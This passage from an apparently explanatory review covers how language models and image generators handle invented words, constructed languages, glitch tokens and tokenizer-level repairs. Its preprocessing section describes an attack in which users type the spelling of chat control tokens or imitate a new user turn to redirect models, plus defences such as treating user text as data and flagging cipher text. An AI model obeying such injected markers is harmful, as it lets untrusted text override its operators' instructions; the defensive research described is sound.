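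A made-up word can also evoke a subject without containing any recognisable part of an existing word. "Woldenbüchel" produced pictures of a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" produced pictures of an old Italian town. "Vacyloraxin", which sounds like a drug name, produced pictures of medicines, and invented Latin species names produced plants or animals. Adding English fragments made the pictures more specific. "Cutiosus adorablensis" produced cute mammals, and "watosus swimensis" produced aquatic animals.

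Millière also points out that a filter based on a list of forbidden words cannot recognise invented ones.

### Do shared tokens explain the pictures?

Shared tokens are a plausible explanation for the bird phrase, but Millière calls this only a possibility and reports no direct test. Such a test would split the same phrase into different tokens, give those to CLIP, and check whether the birds disappear.

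The hybrids provide mixed, indirect evidence. Some, such as "oisvogajaro", ignore the token boundaries of the original words, yet Millière found that they worked just as well. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, in which the hybrid has to preserve whole tokens. Shared tokens could still play a role, because BPE tokenizes each new string from scratch. A hybrid built to contain a token from *oiseaux* may be split differently, and one built without regard to token boundaries may share tokens by accident. Millière doesn't list the tokens of the finished hybrids, so the number they share with the original words is unknown.

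A second model, DALL-E mini, has a different tokenizer. If the effect depended on the exact tokens, the hybrids should often fail there. Some did:

| Hybrid | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | butterflies | butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | butterflies | mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizards | houses |

The first two words contain parts of the same names for a butterfly in a different order, and only one of them worked on both models. But DALL-E mini also has a different architecture and different training data, and Millière suspects that larger models with more data learn stronger associations, so the failures can't be attributed to the tokenizer. The houses may not be random. Millière notes that both the houses and the words looked French, so DALL-E mini may have responded to the general look of the string rather than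 its parts.

None of these results comes with a success rate. Millière shows a few images for each word and calls them consistent, but doesn't count how often the words worked over many images or many words. It is also unclear what would count as an error. *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024) points out that a made-up word has no agreed meaning that its picture must show.

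In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) measured how consistent the images were for each of 200 nonsense words in Stable Diffusion 1.5, another 2022 generator that uses CLIP. The words contained sound clusters with a typical association in English, such as "sn-" with the nose in "snout", "sniff" and "sneeze". On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent images, they averaged 0.371, compared with 0.209 for random control strings. Fraser attributes the higher consistency to the sound clusters, but the three words that scored 1, "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix", contain the English words "nudge", "crash" and "broom". Their consistency may come from these words, which the tokenizer could keep as single tokens.

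CLIP also doesn't seem to register sound the way people do. *IPA-CLIP* (2023) examined where CLIP places invented words that sound like "bridge". None were near "bridge", not even "pridge", which differs by only one letter. Changing a word's first letter can change all its tokens, so the finding fits the tokenizer explanation, though the study didn't test that.

Resemblance in spelling may still matter. To find the real word behind an invented one, *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) multiplied two scores. One was the similarity between CLIP's vector for the real word and its average vector for the images that the invented word produced. The other compared the spellings:

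spelling similarity = 1 − d / m

Here d is the smallest number of single-letter edits that turn one word into the other, and m is the length of the longer word. The resemblance can be loose. The researchers' example, "donudo", is reminiscent of "doughnut", but the two are five edits apart and the longer has eight letters, so their spelling similarity is only 1 − 5/8 = 0.375.

### Invented words in recent text models

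Text models usually receive an invented word as part of a sentence, and the context can supply a meaning that the word's pieces don't. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models could infer an invented word's meaning from the preceding text, much as people do.

The models were worse at inferring a word's grammar from its form. English adjectives such as "asleep" and "afraid" rarely stand before a noun, so people don't say "the asleep boy". People extend this restriction to invented adjectives of the same type, but the models followed it only for familiar ones. GPT-5.4 put 75% of the invented adjectives of this type before the noun, compared with 65% of the other invented adjectives. The researchers mention that people may recognise the invented words as part of this group while models may not. A tokenizer could contribute to this by hiding the initial "a"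 inside a longer token, but the result doesn't show whether it did.

Some made-up words are hard to interpret even when the tokenizer splits them well. *KoAGE* (2026) tested 13 proprietary models on new Korean words. Two-thirds of the official terms were sequences of nouns whose parts supply the meaning, while half of the colloquial words were blends and abbreviations. The colloquial words were the hardest throughout. A blend drops parts of the words it comes from, as English "brunch" keeps only the first two letters of "breakfast". Splitting "brunch" correctly into "br" and "unch" would not restore the missing letters.

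Including a definition in the prompt solved most of this problem. With definitions, the models did even better on words that appeared after their training ended than on older ones. Evidently, given the definitions, they could use the new words however the tokenizer split them.

A developer can also give a made-up word a meaning directly, without relying on its pieces. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave an invented word its own token and trained only that token's vector, using examples of the concept it should express. This was enough for the model to describe the word in ordinary English. For a word that stood for incorrect answers, its description included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers checked such descriptions by putting them into a prompt in place of the word and measuring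 whether they had the same effect on the model's output. An ordinary user can't add a token, so they have to rely on the word's pieces and the context.

### Constructed languages

A constructed language contains thousands of invented words, so it allows a broader test than single examples. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on translation between English and 21 such languages. Some, such as Esperanto and Interlingua, borrow their vocabulary from natural languages, while others, such as Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya, have vocabularies invented from scratch. For example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights opens with "Tote le esseres human nasce libere" in Interlingua and "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf" in Kotava, whose vocabulary is also invented.

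The researchers scored translations with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with the correct one. Open models averaged 35.2 when translating from borrowed vocabularies into English and 14.5 from invented ones. In the opposite direction, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2. Part of this gap is an artefact, because copying an Interlingua sentence unchanged already scores points for words such as "human". The following table subtracts what copying would have earned:

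| Models and direction | Borrowed vocabulary | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, into English | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| Proprietary models, into English | 33.8 | 31.1 |
| Open models, from English | 5.9 | −1.8 |
| Proprietary models, from English | 22.6 | 15.6 |

Open models gained almost nothing on invented vocabularies, but the two proprietary models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, interpreted them nearly as well as borrowed ones. These two use their own tokenizers, so differences in how words are split could be part of the reason. A more likely reason is that they learned more Klingon and Quenya in training, since both languages have many fans who write about them online.

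Borrowed words probably also break into fewer and more meaningful tokens than invented ones, so we can't tell from the gap in the open models alone how much is due to familiarity and how much to fragmentation. The same problem applies to Volapük, which borrows its vocabulary but changes it heavily. The models did much worse on it than on similar languages, but the changes both make the words harder to recognise and alter their tokens.

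Word lists and training tell more, because they add knowledge and leave the cuts as they are. When Jeong and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B dictionary entries for the words in a sentence, its translations into English improved by an average of 9.8 points for invented vocabularies and 5.1 for borrowed ones. They then trained the same model on translated sentences from eight of the languages. These are some of the scores for translation into English:

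| Language | Vocabulary | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klingon | invented | 9.7 | 55.4 |
| Quenya | invented | 19.6 | 74.2 |
| Esperanto | borrowed | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Interlingua | borrowed | 68.3 | 74.3 |

This kind of training doesn't change the tokenizer, so every Klingon word still had the same tokens afterwards, yet the score rose by more than 45 points. Fragmentation therefore can't have been the main obstacle, although it may have slowed the learning. The scores for Klingon and Quenya stayed low until about 16,000 training tokens and then rose steeply, while those for the borrowed vocabularies started high and improved gradually. The test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences, so some of the improvement may reflect recurring phrases.

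There are signs that the model learned the words themselves. For 100 words in each language, the researchers compared the hidden state at the word's last token with the hidden state at the end of its English meaning. They calculated

S = average similarity of matching pairs − average similarity of mismatched pairs

S rose during training, as the last token of an invented word came to carry something like the word's English meaning. This extends the evidence on detokenization to words that no natural language contains.

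Toki Pona, a language of about 130 words, is hard for a different reason. Its words are easy to learn, but a reader has to work out which of many possible things they mean. Its speakers describe a hovercraft as a "water-moving house" and an eel as a "rope fish". The two proprietary models scored 52.1 when writing Toki Pona but only 34.5 when translating it into English, the reverse of the usual pattern.

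### Fragmentation, grammar or unfamiliarity?

Grammar can cause large errors even without invented words. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, asked models to rearrange 45 English sentences according to the rules of nine artificial grammars. The models kept the English stems and added labels for grammatical features. In a language that puts the verb first, "the cat caught the fish" becomes "caught the cat the fish". The error score gave equal weight to word order and labels. The average error was 28.26 for the easiest grammar, modelled on Welsh, and 85.21 for one that deliberately combined rare features.

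This test doesn't remove fragmentation completely, because the difficult grammar requires labels such as "RECPAST-3PLABS-IND-play", which a tokenizer must cut into many pieces. Word-order errors are better evidence because they are counted without regard to the labels. Moving "cat" to an unusual position doesn't change its spelling, so fragmentation is an unlikely cause of these errors. Three models made no word-order errors in the grammars modelled on Arabic and Welsh, which put the verb before the subject and object. Errors were more common with orders that are rare among the world's languages, but the correlation was weak (0.29).

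Of these studies, only *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) directly compares difficulty with fragmentation. The researchers described fictional languages to five models, without giving any examples, and asked for text in those languages. In one translation task, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in one invented system and the future in the other. The models often used such forms as the prompt defined them. When the prompt presented a list of rare letter pairs as the building blocks of a language, these made up 57% of the letter pairs in a typical GPT-4o story. When the same list appeared in the prompt but the task was to write in English, the figure was 0.2%.

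The researchers noticed that tasks with more fragmented answers tended to be harder. In the table, rank 1 means the most fragmented answer or the hardest task. The last two columns give Qwen3-32B's scores with and without written reasoning before the answer, where 1 is best.

| Task | Rank by fragmentation | Rank by difficulty | With reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into digits and punctuation | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
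| Write a story in rare letter pairs | 2 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Translate into invented words | 3 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Add an irrelevant verb to each English verb | 4 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Add a verb with an unrelated meaning | 5 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Write an English story | 6 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Write an English story despite a list of rare letter pairs | 7 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Most of the 0.89 correlation between the two rankings arises because both put three groups of tasks in the same order: those without normal English in the answer, those that modify English, and those in plain English. Within the groups there are five pairs of tasks to compare, and fragmentation correctly predicts the harder task in only two of them. For example, adding a verb with an unrelated meaning was harder than adding one that was merely irrelevant, although its answer was less fragmented.

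Zimmerman and colleagues found that the best single predictor of difficulty was whether the answer contained no typical English. Such an answer is both unfamiliar and fragmented, so seven tasks aren't enough to show which of the two matters. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. They measured fragmentation on one example answer per task and scored the tasks in different ways, which makes their difficulty hard to compare. They also measured the tokens a model has to write, whereas "superbizarre" raises the question of how a model understands the tokens it reads.

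Comparing the two versions of Qwen is more informative, because both use the same tokenizer and had to produce the same answers. In the translation into digits and punctuation, the version with reasoning reached a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. The version without reasoning reached at most 0.06.

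## What happens when a word contains a token the model barely learned?

A glitch token is one that the model rarely or never saw in training. It has hardly any meaning to the model, whereas the token that makes "superbizarre" misleading has the wrong meaning. The glitch token's embedding vector stays near its random starting values or shrinks towards zero. A model that receives such a token may fail to repeat the word that contains it, or may answer as if the user had typed something else.

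### How a useless token enters the vocabulary

Developers normally train the tokenizer before the model, on a smaller sample of text. Any string that is frequent in that sample can become a token. If the string then rarely appears in the model's training text, the model has little chance to learn what the token means.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for tokens that models almost never reproduce on request and found strong signs of a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. Pythia-6.7B, which was trained on the same text as its tokenizer, had 14 such tokens. OLMo-7B, a model of similar size with essentially the same tokenizer but different training text, had more than 170.

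A single document can create a token, because BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents contain it. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens of the programming model StarCoder2 to one file that demonstrated the maximum length of variable names in Java. Other glitch tokens are left over from merging shorter tokens into longer ones, like "safeguar" inside "safeguard". GPT-2's token "TheNitrome" rarely occurs outside the username "TheNitromeFan".

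Another username, "SolidGoldMagikarp", made the problem famous. Rumbelow and Watkins found it in January 2023 while grouping the tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-J by their embedding vectors. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* describes how the same strange tokens kept turning up near the centre of all 50,257 embeddings. GPT-3 models responded erratically to many of these tokens, sometimes giving different answers to the same prompt at settings that should have made the answers identical.

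Commenters on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, the post that announced the discovery, traced several of the names to a Reddit forum where people count upwards by posting successive numbers. The most active members had posted many thousands of times. One commenter suggested that their names therefore appeared often enough to become tokens, but that a later filter removed these nearly wordless posts from the model's training text. This is plausible, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. Land and Bartolo later found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many glitch tokens. GPT-4o's new tokenizer removed the old ones but introduced others, some apparently from Chinese advertisements.

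### How an unusual spelling brings one out

A glitch token does no harm until the tokenizer produces it, and correct spelling often prevents that. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "practition", but the tokenizer normally merges it further into "practitioner" or "practitioners". In a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, the fragment appeared on its own only 13 times, mostly in misspellings. The misspelling "practitionerr" is tokenized as [practition, err] because the rule that forms "err" ranks earlier than the one that completes "practitioner".

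A missing space can have the same effect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked an older GPT-3 model about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the tokenizer split it into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered sensibly. Without the space, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes.

### Tokens that end inside a character

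Byte-level BPE can also produce tokens that contain only part of a character. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counted 1,224 of these incomplete tokens in Llama-3.1's vocabulary and 2,956 in Cohere's Command-R's. An incomplete token can be part of many unrelated characters, so the model depends on the neighbouring token to identify the character. Jang and colleagues suspected that an unusual neighbour would cause errors even if both tokens were common in training.

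They tested this with "improbable bigrams", pairs of incomplete tokens that rarely or never occur together. In the string サーミ能, for example, the character ミ consists of three bytes. The first token contains サー and two of those bytes, and the second contains the remaining byte and 能. The researchers used only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary and counted a failure only if the model couldn't repeat the string in response to any of four prompts. They compared these pairs with pairs of complete tokens that had received about as much training. They also gave the models the original strings again, this time with cuts only between characters. The table shows the failure rates in percent:

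| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Original strings, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 0 | 5 |
| EXAONE-3.0-7.8B | 77 | 20 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 | 0 | 12 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73 | 1 | 1 |
| Command-R | 49 | 8 | 55 |

The last column is the control that the ADT dataset lacks. In four models, failures fell even though the new sequences were longer and non-canonical, so the original tokenization must have caused many of the failures. Command-R didn't improve. Jang and colleagues mention its vocabulary, about twice as large as those of the other models, as one possible reason. They tested only whether models could repeat a string, so the effect on other tasks is unknown.

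Developers can keep incomplete tokens out of a vocabulary, but a tokenizer that must represent any text still needs single-byte tokens. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level tokenizer with fewer tokens than Unicode has characters either cannot represent some text or can produce invalid byte sequences.

### Three ways to find glitch tokens

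Asking a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary takes hours, so Land and Bartolo look for signs of missing training in the embedding vectors instead. Many models have one table of vectors for reading tokens and another for predicting them. A vector in the reading table is updated when its token occurs in the training text. Otherwise it changes only because many training procedures shrink all weights slightly at every step, so the vector of an unused token tends to be very short.

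If a model uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to predict them, training lowers the probability of every token that is not the correct next one. This moves the vectors of all unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, then measure each token's cosine similarity to that average, the same measure that canonicity is based on. A higher similarity suggests that the model barely learned the token.

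They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that ask the model to repeat the tokens, and confirm a token as a glitch token if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%. In OLMo-7B, this found 175 glitch tokens, while testing the whole vocabulary found 191. They confirmed 20 in Llama-2-7B, 556 in Llama-3-8B and 2,450 in Qwen1.5-32B. Confirmed tokens typically make up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. For Qwen, 83% of the tested tokens were confirmed, so there are probably more beyond the 2% limit.

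Li and colleagues first tested all 182,517 tokens in the vocabularies of seven models and found 7,895 glitch tokens. They counted a token as a glitch if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. Their tool, GlitchHunter, relies on the observation that glitch tokens lie close together. It connects each token to its nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into clusters. It then tests a small sample from each cluster, drops the clusters in which no sampled token fails, and repeats the process on the rest. In eight models, 99.44% of the tokens it reported were real glitch tokens, but it found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens in those models. It reduced the average search time from about six hours to under an hour and a half.

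Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. When the model should repeat a token t, they measure the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens v:

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Calculating H for every token would again be slow. GlitchMiner calculates it for one token t₀ and uses the gradient g, which describes how H changes as the embedding vector moves, to estimate it for the 32 nearest tokens:

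H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + g · (e_t − e_t₀)

GlitchMiner tests the eight tokens with the highest estimated entropy and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. Across ten models, its first 1,000 candidates included 612.0 glitch tokens on average, compared with 553.9 for Land and Bartolo's method and 40.9 for GlitchHunter. Among the first 2,000, the averages were 980.1, 885.6 and 93.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, Land and Bartolo's method found 664 in the first 1,000 candidates and GlitchMiner found 568.

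GlitchHunter's low score may partly reflect a different definition, because Wu and colleagues count a token only if a model fails to repeat it in each of three prompts. The definition greatly affects the counts. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 glitch tokens in Llama-2-7B. Wu and colleagues found 532 among the first 2,000 candidates in the chat version, and the results of Li and colleagues imply about 2,300.

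### How common they are in recent open models

The newest counts come from Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, who tested every token of ten models. Like Li and colleagues, they call a token a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. These are the shares of the vocabulary that failed in seven of the models:

| Model | Any of the three tests (%) | Repetition (%) |
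|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.2 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5 | 9.6 |

Most of these tokens are probably not barely learned, since a model can know a token well and still miscount its letters. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, yet the larger one fails on about 6,000 fewer tokens, which suggests that many failures come from a general weakness at such tasks. Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens, by their definition, made up more than 2% of all tokens in three widely used training datasets, which is hard to reconcile with tokens that models almost never see. The share of barely learned tokens in current models is therefore likely well below the 12% to 20% in the table, but nobody has applied Land and Bartolo's stricter test to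 the same models.

No comparable counts exist for closed models. Tang and colleagues cite online reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem hasn't disappeared, but such reports don't show how widespread it is.

### Why deleting the merge rule backfires

Deleting a faulty token's merge rule stops the tokenizer from producing that token, but also from producing longer tokens built from it. Without rule 6, which joins "ne" and "w", the toy tokenizer can no longer produce "new", but it also can't build "newest" and returns [ne, w, est] instead.

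Tang and colleagues found the same side effect in real vocabularies. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer needs it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. After they deleted the rule that forms "rastructure", "Infrastructure" broke into three tokens and failed the tests. Deleting the rules for all glitch tokens repaired about 12,000 of them in this model but broke about 14,000 normal tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, it repaired about 8,100 and broke about 10,300. Deleting more rules to split the words into smaller pieces damaged even more normal tokens.

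### How GlitchPatch replaces a token

GlitchPatch leaves both the tokenizer and the model unchanged and replaces glitch tokens after tokenization. It depends on the tolerance for non-canonical tokenization that *Broken Tokens?* measured. The developer first builds a table of replacements:

1. For each glitch token, find the sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes, using the whole vocabulary and adding at most eight tokens.
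2. Rank them by how often their tokens, and pairs of neighbouring tokens, fail in short tests. Keep the best eight.
3. Test these in complete prompts. Discard any that fail one of three basic checks, and score the rest on twelve other prompts.
4. Test the winner on four new prompts. If it fails any of them, keep the original token.

The score in step 3 is

U = fixed / 12 − 2 × broken / passed − 0.02 × added / 8

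Here "passed" is the number of prompts the model already handled with the original token, "fixed" is the number the replacement improves, "broken" is the number it makes worse, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model passed four prompts and a two-token replacement fixes six others. U is 0.4975, well above the required minimum of 0.05. If it also breaks one of the four, U drops to −0.0025 and GlitchPatch rejects the replacement.

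The tokenizer splits a user's text as usual, and the system then looks up each token number in the table. "Infrastructure" keeps its single token because only the separate token "rastructure" has an entry. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but with the replacement tokens it described the icon library the user meant.

### Repair rates and side effects

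GlitchPatch repaired 80.5% to 91.0% of the glitch tokens across the ten models, with an average of 85.1%. The share of the vocabulary that failed the tests fell from 14.9% to 2.3%. Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with three methods that work inside the model. GlitchCleaner trains a small set of extra weights that activate on glitch tokens, GlitchEdit mixes the embedding vectors of glitch tokens with those of normal tokens, and GlitchProber corrects the model's internal values while the model runs.

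| Method | Repaired (%) | Normal tokens broken, of about 1.58 million | Preparation (hours) | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | 85.1 | 0 | 0.9 | under 0.1% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7 | 713 | 10.4 | about 1% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4 | 182 | 4.3 | none |
| GlitchProber | 24.6 | 382 | 2.2 | about 9.2% |

The zero for GlitchPatch follows from its design, because it leaves a text unchanged unless the text contains a listed token. A replacement could still disturb the words around it. In 1,500 questions about these neighbouring words, six answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. On four general benchmarks, 489 questions contained a replaced token; the answers to five improved and the answers to two got worse. Response time rose by 0.33% to 0.71% for texts with a replacement.

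Much of GlitchPatch's benefit comes from choosing a replacement for each token separately. In Qwen3.8-27B, it repaired 87.5% of the glitch tokens, compared with 41.9% for undoing each token's last merge and 51.3% for splitting every glitch token into single bytes. Five percent of the glitch tokens had no alternative spelling in normal tokens, mostly because they were very short pieces or single bytes.

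The 85.1% probably overstates accuracy in everyday use, because the final tests cover the same three skills as the prompts that selected the replacements, though with different wording. Tang and colleagues also tested 2,000 glitch tokens per model in questions about named things, in sentences to copy and as names in program code. Average accuracy across five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, compared with 57.9% for GlitchCleaner. They give no score for normal words on these tasks, so it's unclear how many of the remaining errors are due to glitch tokens.

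The comparison is limited evidence about further training in general, because GlitchCleaner trains only a small addition to the model. Tang and colleagues didn't test continued training of the whole model on text that contains the neglected tokens, which would address the cause directly. Such training would take far more computation and could change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Preventing the problem before the model is built takes less work. Land and Bartolo advise developers to train the tokenizer on text that resembles the model's training text and to check for unused tokens after a small trial run.

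GlitchPatch's table fits only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild it after any further training. They also need access to the token numbers, which users of a closed model don't have. Because the system looks up tokens one at a time, it would miss an improbable bigram if both of its tokens work normally in other contexts.

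## Which problems can preprocessing catch before the text reaches the model?

GlitchPatch changes the token sequence after the tokenizer produces it. Other measures clean up the text before tokenization or check its tokens, and developers can add them without retraining the model. They work well against unusual characters and token sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. They help much less with a word such as "superbizarre", which contains only ordinary letters and which the tokenizer itself splits misleadingly.

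### Unicode normalization

Unicode often allows several ways of encoding text that looks the same. The letter é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. The first takes two bytes in UTF-8 and the second takes three, so a byte-level tokenizer may return different tokens for them. Normalization converts both to the same form before tokenization. A stronger variant also replaces decorative characters, such as circled or extra-wide letters, with plain ones.

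Tokenizers differ in how much they normalize text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers, and all of them had trouble with decorative characters. Their benchmark also replaces the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical. Normalization does not change the Cyrillic letter, because Unicode treats the two as different letters. Converting every Cyrillic "а" would corrupt Russian text, but a separate check for words that mix alphabets would find most of these substitutions.

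The stronger variant can also change a text's meaning. It turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary one, so 10² becomes 102. The milder variant only unifies different encodings of the same character, so it is safer for mathematics and program code. Neither variant changes "shoestall" or "superbizarre". Deleting invisible characters repairs words they have split, but it can also misspell Persian words, some of which contain one of these characters.

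### Accepting text but not token numbers

After normalization, the service runs the tokenizer itself. If the service accepts only text, users can't choose among the roughly 10⁶⁰ segmentations a single sentence may have. They get the canonical one and have to change the text to get another.

The rule has little downside. Outside users lose access to helpful segmentations, such as grouping digits from the right, which improved Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic, but the service can still apply these itself. The rule does not protect open models, because anyone who runs one can feed it any token numbers.

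Users of a text-only service may still be able to produce tokens reserved for the service. Chat models use control tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends, and many tokenizers convert the typed spelling of such a marker into the real control token. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) found this in all 256 chat tokenizers it examined. Developers can switch on a setting that treats special tokens in users' text as plain text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained exposed even with it on. The setting covers only tokens labelled as special, and many developers don't label the markers for tool calls and written reasoning. It worked for all 16 tokenizers from Meta, Google and OpenAI, but 84.7% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers remained exposed.

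Yang and his co-authors remove the spellings of all control tokens from the tokenizer that processes users' text. The system inserts the control tokens' IDs directly, so users cannot produce a control token by typing its spelling. In their tests, ordinary prompts kept the same tokens. The usual alternative, deleting these spellings from the text, makes it impossible to discuss them. On 200 tasks that involved copying or examining the spellings, the models averaged 59.9% with the new method, 8.5% with normal tokenization and 2.2% with deletion.

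Removing the spellings doesn't stop a model from reacting to plain text that looks like a marker. When the system's instructions only stated the task, text imitating a new user turn still redirected the models in 92.8% of cases, down from 99.9% under normal tokenization. The method helped more when the instructions also told the model to treat the user's text as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, it then cut the rate from 98.3% to 50.0%.

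### Decoding and encoding again

Some systems do receive token numbers, for example from another program or a stored conversation. They can convert the numbers back into text and run the tokenizer on it. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, call this canonicalization and write it as a function of the token sequence t:

φ(t) = encode(decode(t))

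If φ(t) differs from t, the sequence was non-canonical. For BPE, this amounts to the unmerge-and-remerge check of Geng and colleagues, which undoes all merges and then applies the rules again. With the toy tokenizer, it gives these results:

| Sequence received | After undoing all merges | Rules then applied | Result | Canonical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ne, s, t] | n, e, s, t | 1, 2 | [n, est] | no |
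| [new, est, a, t, e] | n, e, w, e, s, t, a, t, e | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | [newest, a, t, e] | no |
| [newest, a, t, e] | n, e, w, e, s, t, a, t, e | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | [newest, a, t, e] | yes |

The first row shows why step 1 is necessary. No merge rule applies to any neighbouring pair in [ne, s, t], so a program that checked only for missing merges would accept it.

The other two rows spell "newestate", the fused form of "new estate". The sequence [new, est, a, t, e] keeps "new" as a separate token, but re-encoding replaces the sequence with one that contains the misleading token "newest". The third sequence, which already contains "newest", passes the check unchanged.

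The same is true of any constructed word, as a short calculation shows. Decoding the tokens of a text s returns s, so

φ(encode(s)) = encode(decode(encode(s))) = encode(s)

When a user types a string s, the model receives encode(s), which is the canonical token sequence for s. Re-encoding removes every non-canonical sequence, but it never changes how a constructed word is split, because that split is already canonical.

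The calculation assumes that decoding returns exactly the original text. According to Geng and colleagues, the tokenizers of Llama and T5 drop the space before a word when that word comes first in the decoded text. A program that decodes "Hello World" token by token would therefore create the fused string "HelloWorld" itself. Decoding the whole sequence at once avoids this.

Re-encoding the full text takes little compute, but repeating it after every token a model writes would be wasteful. Vieira and colleagues found a faster test for BPE that uses only neighbouring tokens. It is occasionally wrong because it ignores pre-tokenization. In GPT-2, for example, two line breaks at the end of a text merge into one token but stay separate if more text follows, so the same pair of tokens can be canonical in one place and not in another. Vieira and colleagues added a list of exceptions for such pairs.

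Re-encoding a conversation before the next turn can also change the tokens in the model's earlier replies, because outputs, especially long ones, may contain non-canonical tokens. The service then has to redo any stored calculations that depend on the old tokens.

Vieira and colleagues' method can rule out every token that would make the output non-canonical during generation. This also slightly improved the models' predictions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of bits needed to encode a Wikipedia passage fell from 248.2 to 245.8.

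Deliberate changes to the tokens, such as GlitchPatch's replacements, have to come after re-encoding, which would otherwise undo them.

### Restoring spaces and correcting spelling

A program that restores missing spaces can repair some fused strings, but it has to guess where the spaces belong. A simple version multiplies the frequencies of the candidate words and chooses the highest product. Suppose that a million words of text contain "move" 200 times, "moves" 40 times, "stable" 40 times and "table" 150 times. For "movestable", the scores are

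- move + stable: 200 × 40 = 8,000
- moves + table: 40 × 150 = 6,000

The program would insert the space where the tokenizer made its misleading cut. The rest of the sentence, in which a man "movestable to another place", suggests "moves table". A language model could compare both complete sentences, since each would have normal spaces and tokens, but this means running a model before the main one. Adding spaces also can't resolve the Chinese example with 客户端, because correct Chinese has no spaces to restore.

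Zhu and colleagues found that neither a spell-checker nor a model asked to repair the text reliably restored accuracy. They also tried a tokenizer-level defence, which reliably detected fragmentation but couldn't undo it.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to typos changing both the content of the tokens and how the model distributes its attention over them. On 100 mathematics problems, restoring only the original embedding vectors recovered 56% of Llama-3.1-8B's lost accuracy, while restoring the original attention as well recovered 71%. Restoring the attention alone made the model worse.

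This may explain why repairs inside a model fail, but not why spell-checking fails. If a spell-checker restores every word, the model receives the original tokens and performs the same calculation as on the clean text. The failures must come from errors that the checker misses or corrects wrongly. For example, a spell-checker can't detect that 48 should have been 49.

Spelling correction can also damage correct text. A spell-checker might change the surname "Mehta" to "Meta". It might also break a program by splitting "fortawesome", which appears in an icon library's package names, into two words. For invented words, it would be safer to keep the original spelling and add the suggested correction as a note for the model.

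### Flagging words with many tokens

A system can also leave the text as it is and flag suspicious parts of it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, do this for text in ciphers and other encodings, using the average number of characters per token. Such text rarely contains the frequent letter sequences that BPE has merged. In one example with GPT-4o's tokenizer, a passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens in English and 294 in a simple cipher:

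- English: 613 / 128 = 4.8 characters per token
- Cipher: 613 / 294 = 2.1 characters per token

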